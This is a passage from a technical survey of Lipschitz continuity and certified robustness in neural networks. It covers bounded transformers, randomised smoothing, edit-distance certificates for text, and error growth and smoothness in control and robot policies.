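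Dividing by the length is discontinuous at zero. For a token with one coordinate, x/|x| jumps from −1 to 1 at x = 0. Programs usually add a small constant c, for example by computing x/√(x² + c). The steepest slope is then 1/√c, or about 316 for c = 0.00001, and this factor enters the product bound at each such normalisation. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that the published code of LipsFormer, an earlier transformer designed to be Lipschitz, sets this constant to zero in one of its normalisations, which may make a Lipschitz bound impossible.

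### Replacing the dot product with a distance

Kim and colleagues propose an attention layer that needs no limit on its inputs. They make the weight Pᵢⱼ proportional to exp(−‖Qxᵢ − Kxⱼ‖²/√k), so that distant tokens receive very little weight. In the example with tokens t, R and −R, the slope at t = 0 becomes

(1 + 4R²e^(−R²)) / (1 + 2e^(−R²)).

This is 1.42 at R = 1 and never exceeds about 1.65. It is almost exactly 1 at R = 10, because the exponential shrinks much faster than R² increases as R grows.

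The layer is Lipschitz if Q and K are the same matrix, but not in general if they differ. The proof also requires an extra matrix multiplication in each of the layer's parallel attention heads. In the maximum norm, the bound grows only logarithmically with the number of tokens, n. With one coordinate per token and all weights equal to 1, the bound is 2.9 for three tokens, 18.7 for a thousand and 43 for a million. In the Euclidean norm, it also contains a factor of √n.

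Kim and colleagues tested how much this change hurts performance by training small transformers to predict the next character in English text. The table gives test losses (lower is better) for models trained with a fixed learning rate.

| Attention | Loss with 2 layers | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1.061 | 1.017, with 8 layers |
| Distance, with Q = K | 1.168 | 1.008, with 12 layers |
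| Distance, divided by its bound | 1.246 | 1.029, with 16 layers |

The distance-based versions did worse with few layers, but in this experiment with small models, both trained with 18 layers, whereas dot-product transformers failed to train beyond ten. The bound covers only the attention layers, so a guarantee for the whole transformer must also account for its other layers and the connections between them.

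### Transformers with an enforced bound

Newhouse and colleagues set a Lipschitz bound for an entire transformer before training and enforce it throughout. They keep the dot product but limit everything around it:

- They cap the size of the token representations and the norm of every weight matrix.
- They divide the dot products by the number of coordinates d instead of √d. Attention is then 1-Lipschitz in their norm if its inputs have size at most 1.
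- They remove layer normalisation and use an activation function scaled to be 1-Lipschitz.
- For a network with N layers, they replace the usual residual connection x + g(x) with ((N − 1)/N)·x + (1/N)·g(x).

Here, the size of a token is the root mean square of its coordinates, which equals its Euclidean length divided by √d. The size of a sequence is the largest token size over all its positions.

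The new residual connection is 1-Lipschitz if g is. If g has constant M, the bound for the layer is 1 + (M − 1)/N. With N = 12 and M = 13, each layer doubles the bound, and twelve layers multiply it by 4,096. Larger weights also allow larger tokens, which make attention steeper, so the bound can become very large even when each weight matrix only moderately exceeds its original limit.

The optimiser affects how easily training can keep the norms small. Newhouse and colleagues use Muon, whose weight updates have a spectral norm of at most the learning rate η. Suppose each step also shrinks the weights, multiplying them by 1 − λη for some λ > 0. If a matrix starts with norm at most 1/λ, its new norm is at most (1 − λη)/λ + η = 1/λ, so its norm never exceeds 1/λ. The more common optimiser AdamW gives no such guarantee, and it produced worse combinations of loss and Lipschitz bound in their experiments.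 For large transformers, they used other methods that also cap the norms.

The table shows results for transformers with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. Accuracy is the percentage of tokens predicted correctly, and the weight limit is measured in the paper's rescaled spectral norm.

| Weight limit | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
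| None (ordinary baseline) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4 | 148,480 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2 | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5 | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5 | 160 |

For ε = 0.1, a Lipschitz bound of 10 gives δ = 0.01, and a bound of 10²⁶⁴ gives δ = 10⁻²⁶⁵. The network that matches the baseline is therefore provably Lipschitz continuous, but its bound is too large to give a useful δ. It also needed four times as much training text.

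The true constant may be far smaller than 10²⁶⁴. The calculation assumes that every layer stretches its input as much as its norms allow, but the largest activation the researchers saw in that network, over 393,000 tokens, was 160. They didn't try the methods that give tighter bounds for ordinary networks. Small activations don't prove that the slopes are small, so the constant's true size is unknown.

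The method works better on a small scale. A transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60 per cent accuracy on Shakespeare's text, and its loss of 1.29 was lower than the 1.47 of a larger published baseline. Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. A small bound is therefore compatible with good performance on an easy task, but their larger experiments did not achieve both on internet text.

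### Randomised smoothing

Another approach, randomised smoothing, leaves the network unchanged. It makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each copy, runs the classifier f on the noisy copies and reports the most frequent answer. The smoothed classifier g returns the answer that would be most frequent over infinitely many copies. It has a guaranteed radius even if f is discontinuous or too complicated to analyse, so f can be a transformer with ordinary attention.

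Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse function, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. Suppose f gives the top class with probability at least p_A on noisy copies of x, and every other class with probability at most p_B, where p_A ≥ p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that g gives the same answer at every input less than

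(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

from x in the Euclidean norm.

This theorem follows from a lemma that Cohen and colleagues credit to Levine and colleagues and to Salman and colleagues (*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, 2019). For each class, let p(x) be the probability that f gives that class on a noisy copy of x. By the lemma, Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for every measurable f, including any classifier a computer can run.

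If we use Φ⁻¹(p) as the score of each class, the theorem becomes a margin certificate. Moving the input by r changes each score by at most r/σ, so the top class keeps the highest score as long as 2r/σ is less than the margin.

For σ = 0.5 and two classes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the margin is 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56, and the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. Brightening all 784 pixels of a digit picture by five grey levels moves it by 0.55, which is within this radius.

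The probability p(x) is itself Lipschitz, with a constant of at most 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.80 for σ = 0.5. This also certifies a radius of 0.4/0.80 = 0.50, because the top probability must fall from 0.9 to 0.5 before the answer changes. No smaller constant is valid for all classifiers, because a classifier with a flat decision boundary reaches this slope where p = 0.5. But the largest possible slope is lower when p is close to 0 or 1, falling to 0.35 at p = 0.9, and using Φ⁻¹ accounts for this.

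| Top probability | Radius from Φ⁻¹(p) | Radius from the constant of p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 0.61 |
| 0.999 | 1.55 | 0.63 |

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius can't be improved if the class probabilities at x are all one knows about f. For two classes, they look for the classifier with probability p_A at x whose probability falls fastest when the input moves. It is the one with a flat decision boundary at right angles to the movement. After a movement of length r, its probability is

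Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).

For p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, this is 0.75 at r = 0.3 and 0.5 at r = 0.64. An actual network may be stable at much larger r, but proving it would require more information about the network.

### The cost of sampling

Nobody can calculate the class probabilities of a large network exactly, so a program estimates them. Cohen and colleagues' procedure has three steps.

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and choose the most frequent class as the candidate.
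2. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies and count how often the candidate occurs. From this count, calculate a lower limit p for its probability that is wrong at most 0.1 per cent of the time.
3. If p is above 0.5, report the candidate with radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

If the candidate receives 90 per cent of the 100,000 votes, the lower limit is about 0.897, and the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.63. The number of copies matters more for larger radii. Even if all n copies receive the same class, the lower limit is only 0.001^(1/n), so for σ = 0.5 the radius can't exceed 0.75 with 100 copies, 1.23 with 1,000 or 1.91 with 100,000.

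The 0.1 per cent is the chance that the procedure reports too large a radius for a given input. Over 10,000 inputs, this could happen about ten times on average. A user can lower the chance by accepting slightly smaller radii or running more copies, but can't reduce it to zero. A proved Lipschitz bound has no sampling error.

In the 2019 experiments, certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. Predicting a class without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the program abstained on 12 per cent of ImageNet pictures, compared with 1 per cent with 10,000 copies. An attacker can make it abstain more often by changing an input so that the two most likely classes are almost tied.

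The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. For a digit picture and σ = 0.5, the noise has a typical Euclidean length of 0.5 × √784 = 14, compared with a radius of 0.64. Clean training pictures contain no such noise, so Cohen and colleagues add the same noise during training. Denoised smoothing avoids retraining the whole classifier by removing noise from each copy before classification. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) instead adapts an existing model with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of parameters.

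More noise allows larger radii but obscures more of the image. With σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of ImageNet test images correctly at radius 0.5, and ordinary accuracy was 67 per cent. At radius 3 they needed σ = 1, and certified accuracy fell to 12 per cent and ordinary accuracy to 44 per cent. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), several later theoretical papers also point to an inherent trade-off between the accuracy and robustness of smoothed models.

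Higher resolution partly offsets the noise. If a picture has four times as many pixels in each direction, averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels reduces the noise to a quarter, so the classifier can tolerate four times the σ. But the same visible alteration affects 16 times as many pixels and has four times the Euclidean length, so the larger radius covers the same alterations as before.

Smoothing compares well with 1-Lipschitz networks in certified accuracy. At radius 1, Cohen and colleagues used smoothing to certify 37 per cent of ImageNet pictures in 2019, while LipNeXt, a 1-Lipschitz network, reached 22.4 per cent in 2026. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2019 figure comes from 500 test pictures and probabilistic certificates. Smoothing also required about 100,000 runs of the network per picture, whereas LipNeXt needs one. Brau and colleagues, in their 2026 tutorial, consider the computation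 and the probabilistic guarantee serious obstacles to using smoothing. These obstacles probably rule it out for a system that must respond within milliseconds, but they matter less for someone who checks a few important decisions afterwards.

### Continuity for text

Gaussian noise makes sense for pixels but not for letters, which aren't numbers. A common distance between texts is the Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.

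Two different texts are at least 1 apart, so with δ = 0.5, the only text within δ of a given text is itself. The output change is then zero, which is less than any ε > 0. Every function on texts is therefore uniformly continuous, even one that assigns classes at random. The earlier proof that decisions must jump doesn't apply, because there is no continuous path from one text to another.

Lipschitz continuity is almost as easy to satisfy. Probabilities differ by at most 1, and different texts are at least one edit apart, so every classifier that returns a probability has L ≤ 1. The bound is informative only when L is smaller than 1. If the reported class has probability 0.95 and L = 0.1 per edit, that probability stays above 0.5 for up to four edits. With L = 1, the bound doesn't guarantee this after even one edit.

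A Levenshtein certificate divides a margin by a Lipschitz constant measured per edit. Consider a classifier that gives every sequence of three consecutive characters a weight between −0.1 and 0.1, adds up the weights and labels the text spam if the sum is positive. Substituting one character changes at most three sequences, and each one's weight changes by at most 0.2, so the sum changes by at most 0.6. An insertion removes at most two sequences and creates at most three, so it changes the sum by at most 0.5. The same bound holds for a deletion. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 0.6. If the sum is 2, three edits change it by at most 1.8 and cannot change the label.

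This calculation works because the classifier ignores where each sequence occurs. If it used a separate weight for each position, inserting one character at the beginning would shift every later character and could change every term in the sum. Such shifts also make it hard to derive an edit-distance guarantee from a Lipschitz bound that compares tokens position by position.

Such a bound can be too loose to be useful even when only one token is replaced. Newhouse and colleagues limit the size of each token's representation to 1, so replacing a token can move the input by up to 2. With L = 10, the scores can then change by up to 20 in root mean square. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one score could change by 20 × √50,000, or about 4,500, if the others stayed the same. The bound of 10 is therefore useful for small numerical disturbances inside the model, but hardly for changes in the text.

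Researchers have also adapted randomised smoothing to text. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, object that its guarantees depend strongly on the kind of change. Random deletion is one kind of noise suited to edits. Suppose a program deletes each character with probability 0.9, classifies what is left and repeats this many times. If two texts are k edits apart, all the characters in which they differ are deleted with probability 0.9^k, leaving identical remainders. The probability of any answer therefore differs between the texts by at most 1 − 0.9^k.

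If the top class has probability 0.95, this guarantees that up to five edits won't change the answer, because the probability stays at least 0.95 − 0.41 = 0.54. But the classifier has to recognise the class of a 100-character message from about ten characters. Deleting fewer characters makes the class easier to recognise but weakens the guarantee.

Edit distance also ignores meaning. "The lift is now working" and "The lift is not working" are one edit apart. If a classifier that reports whether the lift works is certified against any single edit to either sentence, it must give both the same label and so misclassify one of them. Sun and colleagues argue that no fixed distance can suit every task. Changing "I am happy" to "I am sad" reverses the sentiment but keeps the sentence structure, so it should change the output of a sentiment classifier but not that of a sentence-structure classifier.

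### Knowledge continuity

Sun and colleagues therefore measure distances inside the network, between the lists of numbers that a hidden layer computes for two inputs. They also compare losses instead of outputs. Let ℓ(x) be the network's loss on the input x with its correct label, and let z(x) be the output of the chosen layer. They define the volatility at x as the average of

|ℓ(x) − ℓ(x′)| / ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖

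over other inputs x′ drawn from the data. A network is ε-knowledge continuous if its average volatility over all x is below ε. (Here ε limits an average ratio, not an output change.)

Each ratio is a slope, as in the definition of the Lipschitz constant, but knowledge continuity limits the average slope instead of the largest. It can therefore ignore inputs that have no correct answer, such as a random string of letters in a test of sentiment. It also doesn't penalise a correct classifier for treating "happy" and "sad" differently. A network with the same loss on every example has zero volatility, whether that loss is zero or high, so the condition is compatible with accuracy but doesn't guarantee it.

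The resulting guarantee is weaker than a Lipschitz certificate because it only limits the probability that a change of a given size in the hidden layer goes with a large change in loss. If one pair of inputs in a thousand has a slope of 100 and all the others have a slope of 0, the average slope is only 0.1, but an attacker would look for the rare steep pairs. The guarantee also doesn't establish how many words an attacker must change to move the hidden layer by a given distance.

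The scale of the hidden layer is also arbitrary. Tobler and colleagues rescaled the layers of a ReLU network to fool a certifier without changing any of the network's answers. The same rescaling could make the volatility 100 times smaller without making the network any harder to attack. Two networks can therefore be compared by their volatility only if their hidden layers are measured on a common scale, such as the typical distance between the representations of two inputs.

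## Policies that act repeatedly

A controller's action helps determine the next state, which the controller then acts on, whereas a digit classifier's answer has no effect on the next picture. If the cart's controller measures the pole's angle slightly wrong, its push is slightly wrong, the pole ends up at a different angle, and the next push responds to that angle. A δ for a single action is therefore not enough to limit how far the cart and pole can drift over a hundred actions.

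### How an error grows from step to step

Let x_t be the state at step t, u_t = π(x_t) the action that the policy π chooses there, and x_{t+1} = F(x_t, u_t) the next state. Suppose the policy has Lipschitz constant L_π and the dynamics F satisfy

‖F(x, u) − F(x′, u′)‖ ≤ L_x‖x − x′‖ + L_u‖u − u′‖.

Start the system twice, from states δ apart, and let e_t be the distance between the two runs at step t.

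1. The actions at step t differ by at most L_π·e_t.
2. The next states differ by at most L_x·e_t + L_u·L_π·e_t, which is ρ·e_t with ρ = L_x + L_u·L_π.
3. After T steps, the states therefore differ by at most ρ^T·δ.

If ρ is above 1, keeping the error within ε for T steps requires δ = ε/ρ^T. With ρ = 1.1, a hundred steps can multiply an error by about 13,800. The table gives δ for ε = 0.1.

| ρ | δ for 100 steps | δ for 1,000 steps |
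|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.01 | 0.037 | 5·10⁻⁶ |
| 1.1 | 7·10⁻⁶ | 4·10⁻⁴³ |

When ρ is below 1, errors shrink. With ρ = 0.9, an initial error of 0.1 falls below 3·10⁻⁶ within a hundred steps.

For any fixed number of steps, the final state is a Lipschitz function of the starting state. But δ may depend on the number of steps, just as it may depend on the point for a function that is continuous but not uniformly continuous. If ρ is above 1, this bound gives no δ for a system that runs indefinitely.

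Sensors usually make an error at every step, not only at the start. Suppose both runs start from the same state, but in one of them the controller reads each state with an error of at most η. The actions then differ by at most L_π(e_t + η), so each step multiplies the old error by at most ρ and adds at most L_u·L_π·η. For ρ ≠ 1, the total after T steps is at most

L_u·L_π·η·(ρ^T − 1)/(ρ − 1).

With L_x = 1 and L_u·L_π = 0.1, ρ is 1.1 and the total can reach about 13,800η after a hundred steps, so the sensor must be accurate to about 7·10⁻⁶ to keep the total within 0.1. With L_x = 0.8 and the same policy, ρ is 0.9 and the total never exceeds 0.1η/(1 − 0.9) = η, so the controller can tolerate a reading error of 0.1 for as long as it runs.

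### Why a smooth policy isn't enough

Making the policy smoother can't reduce ρ below L_x. The system x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t + u_t, a crude model of a pole that leans a little further at every step, shows why this matters. A policy that applies no control has L_π = 0, and the distance between any two runs grows by 10 per cent per step. The policy u = −0.6x has L_π = 0.6 and turns the system into x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t, which halves that distance at every step. Any policy with L_π below 0.1 corrects too weakly to stop the distance from growing.

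ρ can be very pessimistic. In the same example with u = −0.6x, ρ is 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7, and the formula gives δ = 9·10⁻²⁵ for a hundred steps, although δ = 0.1 is safe. This happens because the derivation adds the effect of the action to the effect of the state, while a good controller makes them cancel.

To keep this cancellation, one can add the effects as matrices before taking a norm. The matrix

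∂F/∂x + (∂F/∂u)·(∂π/∂x)

describes how a small change in the state affects the next state, including the policy's response. If its norm is at most c < 1 throughout a convex region that the system never leaves, each step shrinks errors by at least the factor c. In the example, the matrix is the single number 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5, which is exact.

The condition that the system never leaves the region needs its own proof, for example by checking a grid of states. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda, 2026), a theoretical paper on training controllers, assumes this condition. It takes the dynamics, the costs and the policy to be Lipschitz on a compact invariant set, meaning a closed and bounded set that the system doesn't leave, and calls such assumptions standard and not restrictive. For the leaning pole without a controller, the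 only such set is the point x = 0.

In continuous time, Veeravalli and colleagues use the same combination of matrices to calculate how the state responds to a change in the policy's parameters. The simple bound is even weaker there. If F gives the state's rate of change instead of the next state, the bound allows an error to grow by a factor of up to e^((L_x + L_u·L_π)t) over a time t. The exponent is never negative, so the bound can't show that errors shrink. For dx/dt = −x, the bound grows as e^t, while the actual error shrinks as e^(−t).

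The choice of norm also affects ρ. For example, suppose that at each step of a system without a controller, the first coordinate becomes 0.5x₁ + 10x₂ and the second becomes 0.5x₂. An error of 0.01 in x₂ causes an error of 0.1 in x₁ at the next step, so L_x is above 10, yet all errors decay to zero. If we measure x₂ in units a hundred times smaller, the coefficient 10 becomes 0.1 and L_x falls below 0.6. For the cart and pole, the success of a stability proof can therefore depend on how many radians we treat as equivalent to one metre.

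A control system can be robust even with a discontinuous policy. For example, a thermostat might lower the temperature by 0.1 degrees at each step when the room is above the target and raise it by 0.1 degrees otherwise. This policy has no finite Lipschitz constant, because the action jumps at the target. But a room that starts within 0.1 degrees of the target stays within 0.1 degrees, so two runs that start in this range never differ by more than 0.2 degrees.

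### When a value function is Lipschitz

The tolerance ε may apply to a controller's total performance instead of its path. Reinforcement learning, which trains policies by trial and error, measures this performance with a value function. The value V(x) is the expected sum of rewards from state x onwards, with the reward k steps ahead multiplied by γ^k for some discount factor γ below 1.

Rachelson and Lagoudakis (2010), in *On the Locality of Action Domination in Sequential Decision Making*, give a condition under which values are Lipschitz. Let L_r be the Lipschitz constant of the reward and L_p that of the transitions, where the input distance is the change in the state plus the change in the action. If

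γ·L_p·(1 + L_π) < 1,

then the value of taking a given action first and following the policy afterwards has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_r/(1 − γ·L_p·(1 + L_π)).

The Lipschitz bound on the value follows from how errors grow. With L_x = L_u = L_p, the growth factor ρ is L_p(1 + L_π). A change of size t in the state and action alters the reward k steps later by at most L_r·ρ^k·t, and discounting multiplies this by γ^k. Summing over all k gives a total change of at most L_r·t/(1 − γρ), provided γρ < 1. This condition allows errors to grow somewhat. With ρ = 1.1 and γ = 0.9, the value has a Lipschitz constant of at most 100·L_r, but with γ = 0.99, γρ exceeds 1 and the bound no longer applies.

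The value can then be extremely sensitive to the starting state. Suppose the state lies between 0 and 1 and grows by 10 per cent per step until it reaches 1, and the reward at each step equals the state. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible value is 100. A state that starts at 0 stays there and has value 0, while one that starts at 0.0001 reaches 1 after 97 steps and has a value of about 42. The value function is continuous, but it is so steep near 0 that no Lipschitz constant exists.

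A designer can build the policy so that L_π is bounded. L_p and L_r are properties of the environment, and researchers usually assume that they exist without measuring them. This assumption is doubtful for a walking robot, because a foot that just clears a step and one that just catches it lead to very different states. A reward that stops when the robot falls is also discontinuous. Anyone who relies on the theorem should also check that γρ < 1, since finite constants alone don't guarantee it.

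### Certificates for imitated behaviour

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy the actions that an expert took in recorded states. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, prove a limit on how much value such a policy can lose if someone alters every reading by up to δ. For a policy that returns probabilities over actions, and rewards between 0 and R, the loss is at most

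R·L_π·δ/(1 − γ)².

Here L_π measures changes in the action probabilities by total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions. The proof multiplies the largest possible value, R/(1 − γ), by the largest change in the action probabilities, and then by 1/(1 − γ) because the change can occur at every step. It needs no assumption about how smooth the environment is.

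The bound is very loose. On CartPole, a simulated version of the cart and pole, every step earns a reward of 1. With the common choice γ = 0.99, the certificate is 10,000·L_π·δ, while no policy can have a value above 100. The bound is informative only if L_π·δ is below 0.01. In the experiment, Wu and colleagues set a target of 10 for the Lipschitz constant and used noise of up to 0.1. Even if we take 10 as the constant of the scores and use the best possible conversion to probabilities, L_π is 5 and the certified bound on the loss is 5,000.

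For policies that output an action directly, the certificate requires the reward and the transitions to be Lipschitz. The distance between next states is measured by total variation here too, which removes the condition γρ < 1 but places a much stronger requirement on the environment. In a deterministic environment, two different next states are at total variation distance 1 however close together they are, so normally no finite Lipschitz constant exists. The walking simulators in the experiments are deterministic once an episode has started, so this certificate doesn't apply to them.

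The bound on the network itself is sound. Wu and colleagues rescale each layer so that its norm equals a trainable number, and the product of these numbers bounds the network's Lipschitz constant. In the maximum norm, a layer's norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, so the program can compute it exactly. A penalty pushes the product down toward a chosen target but has no effect below it. Training may end with the product above the target, but the product is still a valid bound.

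The researchers recorded 100 runs of a trained expert on each task, cloned it four times with different random seeds, and tested the clones with random noise and two kinds of attack. The table gives average total rewards without noise and under the most damaging disturbance they tried.

| Task | Largest noise | Ordinary cloning | With the Lipschitz penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.03 | 3,340 / 889 | 3,330 / 1,094 |
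| Walker2D (two legs) | 0.03 | 4,378 / 1,394 | 4,370 / 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 0.03 | 5,399 / 2,348 | 5,313 / 3,548 |
| CartPole | 0.10 | 483 / 186 | 473 / 207 |

The penalty reduced performance only slightly without noise and helped on every task, although the results under attack varied widely, with standard deviations of 1,551 and 1,689 on Walker2D. A rival method, which trains the policy to act similarly at nearby states, did about as well as ordinary cloning under the worst disturbance. Wu and colleagues warn that setting the target constant too low makes the policy imitate the expert poorly even without noise.

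Smoothness can't solve the main problem of imitation, which is that the clone's own mistakes lead it to states missing from the recordings. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that this can happen even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the dynamics are stable, so that the effect of any single disturbance dies away exponentially. In the worst case, every method that learns a smooth, deterministic policy only from the expert's recordings makes larger errors in use than on the expert's states, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

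Dynamics that are stable without feedback can become unstable with the clone's feedback. If the expert's recordings cover only a thin set of states, they may not determine how the policy should respond just outside that set. A clone can then match the expert's actions almost perfectly on the recorded states and still respond to small deviations in a way that enlarges them.

The theorem doesn't apply when the recordings are spread out enough. It also doesn't apply to policies that are non-smooth, use memory or vary their randomness strongly from state to state. Simchowitz and colleagues see this as one reason for the success of two popular methods in robotics: action chunking, in which a policy commits to several actions at once, and diffusion policies, which generate actions from random noise. Requiring a policy to be smooth and to read only the current state would exclude both.

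### Smooth policies on robots

In robotics, the usual aim of a Lipschitz constraint is to stop vibration. A simulator may carry out every command instantly, so a policy trained in it may change motor commands abruptly. Real motors can't follow such commands, so the robot shakes.

Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a policy for TOCABI, a 1.8-metre, 100-kilogram humanoid robot. The policy reads 49 numbers and sets the torque of 12 leg joints 250 times a second. They divided every weight matrix by its spectral norm and multiplied the last layer by a coefficient λ, which should limit the Lipschitz constant of the average action to λ. The limit is approximate because they estimated the norms by power iteration.

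They also claim a limit on how quickly the logarithm of an action's probability changes with the state, valid for 95 per cent of random actions. That figure is correct for one joint, because about 95 per cent of a normal distribution lies within two standard deviations of its mean. With 12 independent joints, only about 2 per cent of actions lie that close to the mean, so the derivation doesn't apply. However, the slopes they estimated during training did stay below the limit.

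In simulation, the average change in torque between steps was 27.4 without a constraint, 21.3 with λ = 1 and 9.3 with λ = 0.2. With λ = 0.1, the robot failed to learn. Without a constraint, the real robot vibrated and couldn't walk, but with λ = 0.2 it walked in all three kinds of test. It followed commands less accurately than with a gradient penalty, an alternative that discourages steep slopes at sampled states. The squared error in forward walking was 0.032 with λ = 0.2 and 0.016 with the gradient penalty. Training needed 19 gigabytes of graphics memory with the gradient penalty and 12 with spectral normalisation.

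Each test on the real robot lasted five seconds, or 1,250 actions. Even with ρ = 1.01, an error could grow 250,000-fold in that time under the simple error bound. Shin and colleagues bound only the policy, not the robot's dynamics, so the evidence that the whole system is stable comes from the tests. They acknowledge that their simulated measurements couldn't always predict vibration and that the final check required the physical robot.

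He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, constrain the policy together with the motor controller that carries out its commands. On their robot, a Unitree G1, the policy chooses target positions for the joints, and the motor controller pulls each joint towards its target like a spring with stiffness K_p. If the policy moves the target when the joint moves, the effective stiffness is

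K_p(I − αJ),

where J is the matrix of the policy's slopes and α scales its output. Making the policy smoother brings J closer to 0 and the stiffness closer to K_p. To make the robot softer than its motor controller, the policy has to respond to joint movements, and an ordinary Lipschitz limit discourages this. He and Nakamura therefore set a limit on the effective stiffness instead. They also found that an ordinary Lipschitz limit much below 2.0 made their robot unstable, as the leaning pole would suggest.

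The method uses a penalty and does not prove a bound. In one simulated test, the hand had a stiffness limit of 200 newtons per metre, but its displacement under a 40-newton load gave an estimated stiffness of about 400. In another test, the measured values stayed within the limit, but they covered only a random sample of directions. The method still helped on the real robot. When a falling 2.5-kilogram weight jerked its hand, the oscillation settled in 1.2 seconds instead of 2.4.

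Other penalties compare the policy's actions at neighbouring states. L2C2, a method that Kobayashi introduced in 2022, takes a state and the one that followed it, picks a random point in a box around the first state whose size depends on the distance to the second, and penalises a difference between the policies at the two points. This encourages local smoothness where the system actually moves. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, report that the original version hardly smoothed anything, for three reasons:

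- In a state with many coordinates, at least one coordinate of a random point is almost always near the edge of the box. The method gave less weight to distant points, so it gave nearly all points a low weight.
- Its measure of the difference between policies levelled off for large differences, so the worst cases produced almost no gradient.
- It averaged the penalty over all the sampled points, although a Lipschitz constant depends on the largest slope.

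The new version changes the weights, uses an unbounded measure and emphasises the largest differences. It produced smoother actions in all six combinations of three tasks and two training algorithms, and higher rewards in five. With it, a real four-legged robot stayed upright during sudden changes of direction that made it fall under the ordinary policy. However, stronger smoothing slowed a simulated four-legged walker whose task was to run fast. The method still examines only sampled points, so it doesn't give a valid L_π.

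Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, train a model to predict the next action from the previous state and penalise the policy for departing from that prediction. They also penalise sudden changes in the trend of the actions. On six simulated tasks, the method reduced a measure of high-frequency movement by an average of 43.3 per cent with one training algorithm and 27.9 per cent with another. On a simulated robot arm, the average distance from the target fell from 0.90 to 0.62 centimetres.

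Their theory assumes that the noise is bounded and that the next state is a Lipschitz function of it. They argue that real dynamics are usually smooth enough for this. But the prediction penalty doesn't necessarily limit the policy's slope. Without noise or random actions, the previous state determines the next action exactly, so a perfect predictor makes this penalty zero however steep the policy is. The reductions in the experiments are therefore evidence that the method works on those tasks, but they don't establish a Lipschitz constant for the policy.

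### An obstacle in the middle of the road

For some tasks, continuity is the wrong requirement for a policy. Suppose a vehicle drives at a steady speed towards an obstacle two metres wide and may pass it on either side. Let s be its sideways position at the start, with 0 in the middle, and y(s) its sideways position when it reaches the obstacle. If the policy and the dynamics are continuous, so is y, because it is a composition of continuous functions.

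A vehicle that starts far enough to the left passes the obstacle on the left, with y(s) below −1, and one that starts far enough to the right passes it on the right, with y(s) above 1. By the intermediate value theorem, y(s) = 0 for some start in between, and from that start the vehicle drives into the middle of the obstacle. More training can't remove this collision as long as the policy stays continuous and the vehicle keeps moving.

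A smaller Lipschitz constant increases the minimum width of the band of starting positions from which the vehicle hits the obstacle. The value of y must rise from −1 to 1 between the starting positions from which the vehicle passes on the left and those from which it passes on the right. If y has Lipschitz constant L, this takes an interval at least 2/L metres wide. The band is therefore at least 20 centimetres wide for L = 10, but could be as narrow as 0.15 millimetres for L = 13,800, which ρ = 1.1 allows after a hundred steps.

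Leslie Lamport generalised this argument in *Buridan's Principle*, written in 1984 and published in 2012. The title refers to a donkey that starves midway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Lamport treats the donkey's position after a given time as a continuous function of its starting position. If the donkey reaches one bale from some starting positions and the other bale from others, there must be a starting position from which it has reached neither by that time. His principle is that no device can always make a discrete decision within a fixed time based on a continuous range of inputs. One of his examples is a driver who must decide whether to stop at a railway crossing or cross before the train.

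A rule such as "go left if in doubt" doesn't avoid Lamport's principle, because the donkey must then decide whether it is in doubt. The principle also applies to computers. Comparing two stored numbers takes a fixed time, but a sensor must first turn a continuous signal into a stored number, and the circuit that does this can remain between two values. Engineers reduce the risk by giving the circuit more time, since the probability that it is still between values falls exponentially. For a vehicle, this risk is usually negligible compared with that of a deliberately smooth policy. The principle is therefore only a weak objection to discontinuous software, and it gives designers a strong reason not to demand continuity where the task requires a choice.

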